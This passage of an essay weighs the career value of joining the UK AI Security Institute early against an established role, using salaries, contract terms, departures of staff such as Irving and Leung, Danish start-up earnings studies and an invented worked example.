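None of these reports explains why access came back so quickly. It may be because AISI had made itself useful, as a defender of the early joiners might say, but The Straits Times treats the reversal as part of a softer American line on international safety work. A British law might not have helped much either. Parliament could perhaps demand tests of models on sale in Britain, but it would struggle to obtain an unreleased model that an American company was prepared to keep in the United States.

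### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official, became its director in February 2024. Reich joined that April as roughly the fifth hire, on the same day as Paul Christiano, who had advised the British Taskforce. Like AISI, the institute was meant to test models that companies shared voluntarily, mainly for dangers to national security.

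It had far less money. Congress never authorised or funded it, so it ran on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Reich thought one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford lent him and kept paying him.

Reich joined the institute early, hoping to use it as a platform to get AI researchers to adopt the kind of professional responsibilities that doctors and lawyers recognise sooner than they otherwise would. He left after nine months. He had other projects and part of his sabbatical remaining, and in January 2025, with a new administration about to take office, he couldn't tell what would happen to the institute.

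The institute held up better than Reich might have feared. In March 2025, as far as he knew, most of the people hired under President Biden were still working there and no company had withdrawn from the voluntary arrangement. Elizabeth Kelly and a few others had chosen to leave. He worried most that blanket cuts to recently hired federal employees would accidentally strip the institute of much of its staff. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after the British had dropped "safety" from their institute's name. Testing before release survived in America too, and by September 2026 the White House was insisting that American tests come first.

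The British institute grew much larger than the American one, and differences in staff are the least likely explanation. The Americans had also recruited well, and the two institutes had run several joint tests. Funding explains the difference more directly, but it was a political decision. Sunak's government had given the British institute a large budget and a long-term promise of more. Congress made no such promise, and President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office.

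Politics also helps to explain why both survived. Reich thought the American institute's focus on national security had helped, because a new administration would worry about biological weapons and cyber-attacks as much as the old one had. In 2025, British ministers similarly disowned work on bias but kept the tests for dangerous capabilities. Two institutes are too few to be sure, but on this evidence an early joiner's work was more likely to last if a later minister could describe it as security work.

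## Early joining compared with an established role

An early joiner who shaped a lasting norm might still have done more good in another job. That depends a lot on the job. In 2023, a safety researcher at OpenAI, a professor and a software developer in another government department would each have given up something different to join AISI.

### What the job cost

People leaving AI companies gave up the most money. The Star reported in May 2026 that staff below the senior leaders at the AI Security Institute (AISI) could earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000, and that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages. In AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for researchers and engineers, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, but nearly half of the top figure is an allowance, so the contribution at that level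 is about £21,600, or 15% of total pay.

Early recruits got similar terms. *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), an advert from DSIT, the science department that then housed AISI, offered £65,000 to £135,000. The same jobs site listed a senior software developer's post at HM Land Registry for about £46,000 to £51,000, so joining AISI could mean a large pay rise for a technical civil servant.

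Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, gave up more than salary when he sold his stake. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. That would be a 225-fold rise, though each share would gain less because companies issue new shares when they raise money. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. In 2023, few people could have predicted such a rise, so recruits who turned down company shares probably underestimated what they were giving up.

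For someone who would have donated most of a company salary, the lost donations also count against joining. An extra $1 million a year would pay for about five people at AISI's top salary, before tax and overheads. But Hogarth said in 2023 that the budget was no barrier to hiring, and AISI was short of researchers, so it probably needed another researcher more than extra funding.

Jobs at AISI were also temporary. The 2024 software post was for 18 to 24 months, as a fixed-term job or a secondment. DSIT said in *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, that many of its recent hires outside open competition were technical staff for AISI, some of them on short-term appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 AISI appointments for April to September 2025,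 including the heads of testing and alignment, all for 24 months. The list covers only well-paid staff who came in through class approvals, so other contracts may have been longer.

A two-year contract makes the job easier to try, and some staff told The Star that they were doing a "tour of duty". But a person on that contract may have to leave before settling an argument that takes three years to win.

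The security conditions were mostly a nuisance. Recruits in 2024 had to pass a criminal record check and a basic security check, and by 2026 AISI strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorism check. The 2024 advert offered no visa sponsorship, which could have ruled out researchers who had no right to work in Britain and no employer to second them.

Leaving could be more complicated. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply for a year after a civil servant leaves, or two years for senior grades. Leavers must apply for approval if they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years, or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. AISI's testers deal with several rival AI companies, so many would probably have to apply before joining one. The department can restrict what they work on, impose a waiting period or advise against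 the job. It makes some allowance for people returning to a former profession.

The delays may be short in practice. DSIT (2026) published decisions on four senior leavers from early 2026. All four started their new jobs within three weeks, but were banned from lobbying the government for one or two years. None of them came from AISI or went to a company that develops frontier models. A tester moving from examining Anthropic's models to working for OpenAI might well have to wait longer.

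For a researcher, the limits on the research may matter more than any of this. AISI keeps a lot of its research private, and private work does little for a scientific reputation. Its researchers also aren't told how companies train their leading models, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants to study training methods and could do so inside a company. A university researcher might find AISI more attractive, because it offers access to several models before release and plenty of computing power.

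### What it offered in return

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said AISI had given him three things that OpenAI and DeepMind had not: closeness to the national security agencies, closeness to policy, and the ability to talk to other governments as part of a government. He said some governments listen only to other governments. When AISI presented research by METR and Apollo, two independent groups that test AI models, alongside its own, he said, officials abroad took more notice than if those groups had gone to them directly.

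In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. A university researcher would have had little chance of doing the same work.

Staff could also take on responsibility young, as Davies did. In its 2026 advert, AISI promises talented recruits that they will "own important problems early". This is partly because AISI is short of senior people. Irving said it finds strong junior staff much more easily than senior researchers, and that they sometimes need more experienced advice. A young researcher might get more responsibility at AISI but better supervision in a company.

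Freedom from commercial pressure was a large part of AISI's appeal to Irving. He thought most people in AI companies meant well but the market constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. Safety work in a company also helps the company build more capable AI. Irving believed the benefits often outweighed this risk, but the argument still made him uncomfortable. People who share that worry have reason to lower their estimate of the good they would do in a company. AISI has constraints too, because it answers to ministers, who ruled out work on bias in 2025.

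One advantage of joining early was that Irving found AISI slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind, partly because it was small. It became a little more bureaucratic as it grew.

### Irving's two comparisons

Irving has twice compared AISI with company safety teams, both times while recruiting. In 2024 he judged that his impact would be much larger at AISI, and he ended by asking technical people to apply. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he still recommended government work and invited senior researchers to take his job.

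When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. In 2026 he called this "a bad take". Some work, such as training at full scale or examining the inside of the newest models, is easiest in a company. But people who do that work can come to think it is the only kind that matters. He argued that this, together with shared tastes and some groupthink, limits company safety teams to a narrow set of strategies and leaves plenty for outsiders to try.

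If he is right, a researcher loses less by leaving a company than Irving assumed in 2024. That helps the case for AISI and for any independent research group equally. Irving was leaving AISI to start such a group.

In the interview he went further and said that safety researchers in AI companies were, on the margin, wrong to stay. He argued that the companies already have many safety researchers, so each additional one adds less than they would in a government or a non-profit. He expected researchers to object that nobody else was pursuing their particular agenda. He answered that they should think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, and that their colleagues would take over at least some of their work. He added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

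This is a good argument for senior people, since AISI struggles to find them. It is weaker for junior people, who may be about as easy to replace at AISI as in a company. It also doesn't work for a researcher whose project depends on a company's models and would stop if they left.

Irving's situation makes his advice harder to weigh. When he was interviewed, he was hiring for his own non-profit, so recommending government jobs meant sending people to a competing employer, but he recommended non-profits in the same answer. His interviewer, Reed (2026), had been his colleague at AISI. Diminishing returns apply as much to someone joining in 2026 as to someone who joined in 2023. Irving even thought 2026 was an especially good time for many technical people to work in government.

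### Where early joiners went next

Some early joiners have done very well. Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025 while remaining AISI's chief technology officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that she also became security adviser to the new AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

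Ilott became the science department's interim director general for AI, also in August 2025. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the advertised permanent post involved leading 500 staff and overseeing AISI. Founding a successful institute presumably helped Ilott reach that rank, but Ilott already held a senior post in Downing Street before AISI and might have reached it anyway.

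Irving founded Sequent, soon renamed Resolution, with researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Given his earlier record, Irving could probably have raised money without having worked at AISI. AISI contributed more clearly through the colleagues he took with him, who had already run a £30 million programme of alignment grants.

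The careers of Krueger and Bradley are less useful as evidence. Krueger returned to work much like what he had done before, and neither man's departure alone shows whether his time at AISI improved or damaged his prospects.

These examples could mislead anyone considering an offer, because governments announce the appointment of a prime minister's adviser but not a software engineer's move to an ordinary job when a contract runs out. A fair test would follow everyone who joined and compare them with similar people who went elsewhere.

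### Early employees in Denmark

Official records in Denmark link every resident to an employer and to yearly earnings. Burton, Dahl and Sorenson (2018), in *Do Start-Ups Pay Less?*, used the records for 1991 to 2006 to compare the pay of similar people starting new jobs. The smallest firms paid 10% to 15% less than the largest. Younger firms paid slightly more than older ones, by less than 5%, so a typical start-up paid less because it was small.

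Starting pay could still be a poor guide to earnings over a whole career. In *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?*, Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021) tracked people's earnings for ten years after they changed jobs, even if they later moved to other employers. They defined start-ups as firms no more than four years old, and excluded owners and anyone who had worked there from the first day. Start-up employees earned about 17% less over the decade than people who joined older firms.

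Part of that gap existed because start-ups hired people who would have earned less anywhere. The researchers therefore matched each start-up employee with two people who had moved to large, established firms in the same year. All three had the same sex, year of birth, years of education and previous occupation, and nearly the same previous earnings. The gap fell to 8%, or about $27,000 over ten years.

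People who joined a start-up before it had 50 employees earned about 10% less than the similar workers they were matched with, while those who joined later earned about 2% more. Among people with postgraduate degrees, early employees earned about 13% less than their matches, and later ones earned no more. Spells of unemployment explained most of the early employees' loss. Many also moved from one small firm to another and never reached the large firms that paid better. Only 3% stayed at a start-up that grew large, and they earned about 2% more than their matches.

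These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AISI. A government institute doesn't go bankrupt, and AI researchers can usually find other work, so the main cause of the Danish losses is mostly absent. But few Danish firms pay staff in shares, which were much of what AISI's recruits from AI companies gave up. The studies also measured earnings, and most early joiners didn't join for the money.

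In Denmark, people who joined a firm after it had succeeded got the career benefits without the early risk. AISI's growing reputation suggests the same was true there. Someone joining mainly for career capital would have done better to wait.

### A worked example

Leverage is the stronger reason to join early, and an example with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose a good norm, such as publishing test methods, produces 100 units of benefit for each year it lasts, and an early joiner has a 10% share in setting it. That share is worth 10 units a year. If there is a 30% chance that someone else in the post would have chosen worse, the joiner's own contribution is 3 units a year, or 15 units if the norm lasts five years on average.

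In an established role, the same person would produce 4 units a year more than a replacement would, or 8 units over the two years of a typical AISI contract. The early post produces much more than that. But if the norm lasts only two years, the early post produces 6 units, less than the established role. The two jobs produce the same amount if the norm lasts about 2.7 years.

| Invented case | Share in setting the norm | Chance a replacement chooses worse | Years the norm lasts | Units |
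|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiner | 10% | 30% | 5 | 15 |
| Early joiner, short-lived norm | 10% | 30% | 2 | 6 |
| Early engineer, easy to replace | 3% | 10% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Later hire | 1% | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Established role for two years | – | – | – | 8 |

The easily replaced engineer does no better than the later hire, despite joining at the start. Many engineers who joined AISI in its first year were probably closer to this case than to the first.

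The example favours early joiners in one way, because it leaves out the chance that the replacement would have chosen better. If that chance were 20%, the early joiner's advantage would fall from 30% to 10%, and the total from 15 units to 5. This chance is easy to overlook because people tend to assume their own judgement is better than a stranger's.

This estimate understates the job's value by leaving out its ordinary work, such as testing models and advising officials. A later hire with 1.5 units from shaping norms needs only another 3.25 a year from that work to match the established role. If Irving is right about diminishing returns in AI companies, a good senior researcher could manage that.

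In 2023 and 2024, joining a new institute early best suited a senior person who was hard to replace, had a particular decision to influence and could afford two years on lower pay. Shaping norms was a much weaker reason to join for a young engineer with a good company offer, though the work itself might have been reason enough.

### Joining now

In late 2026, the argument for joining early mostly no longer applies to an ordinary technical recruit. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so an equal share in any decision would be about 1%, and it has already made many of its decisions about how to test and hire. It makes more sense for such a recruit to compare the daily work, colleagues and pay with those of other jobs.

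A few people who join an established institute could still have a founder's influence. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Chief Research Officer* to lead the institute alongside its director, take responsibility for its technical vision and decide which areas it should focus on. The salary was £230,000 to £240,000, well above the £174,000 maximum for the director general who would oversee the whole institute. Whoever took the job would have more say over AISI's direction than almost any engineer who joined in 2023.

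There may be openings at less senior levels too. In its 2026 advert for researchers and engineers, AISI sought people whose ideas for controlling and investigating future AI agents did not fit any of its existing lines of work. It promised only that it would contact them if a suitable role came up. Someone who got such a role could help decide how AISI approaches a new problem, three years after the institute opened.
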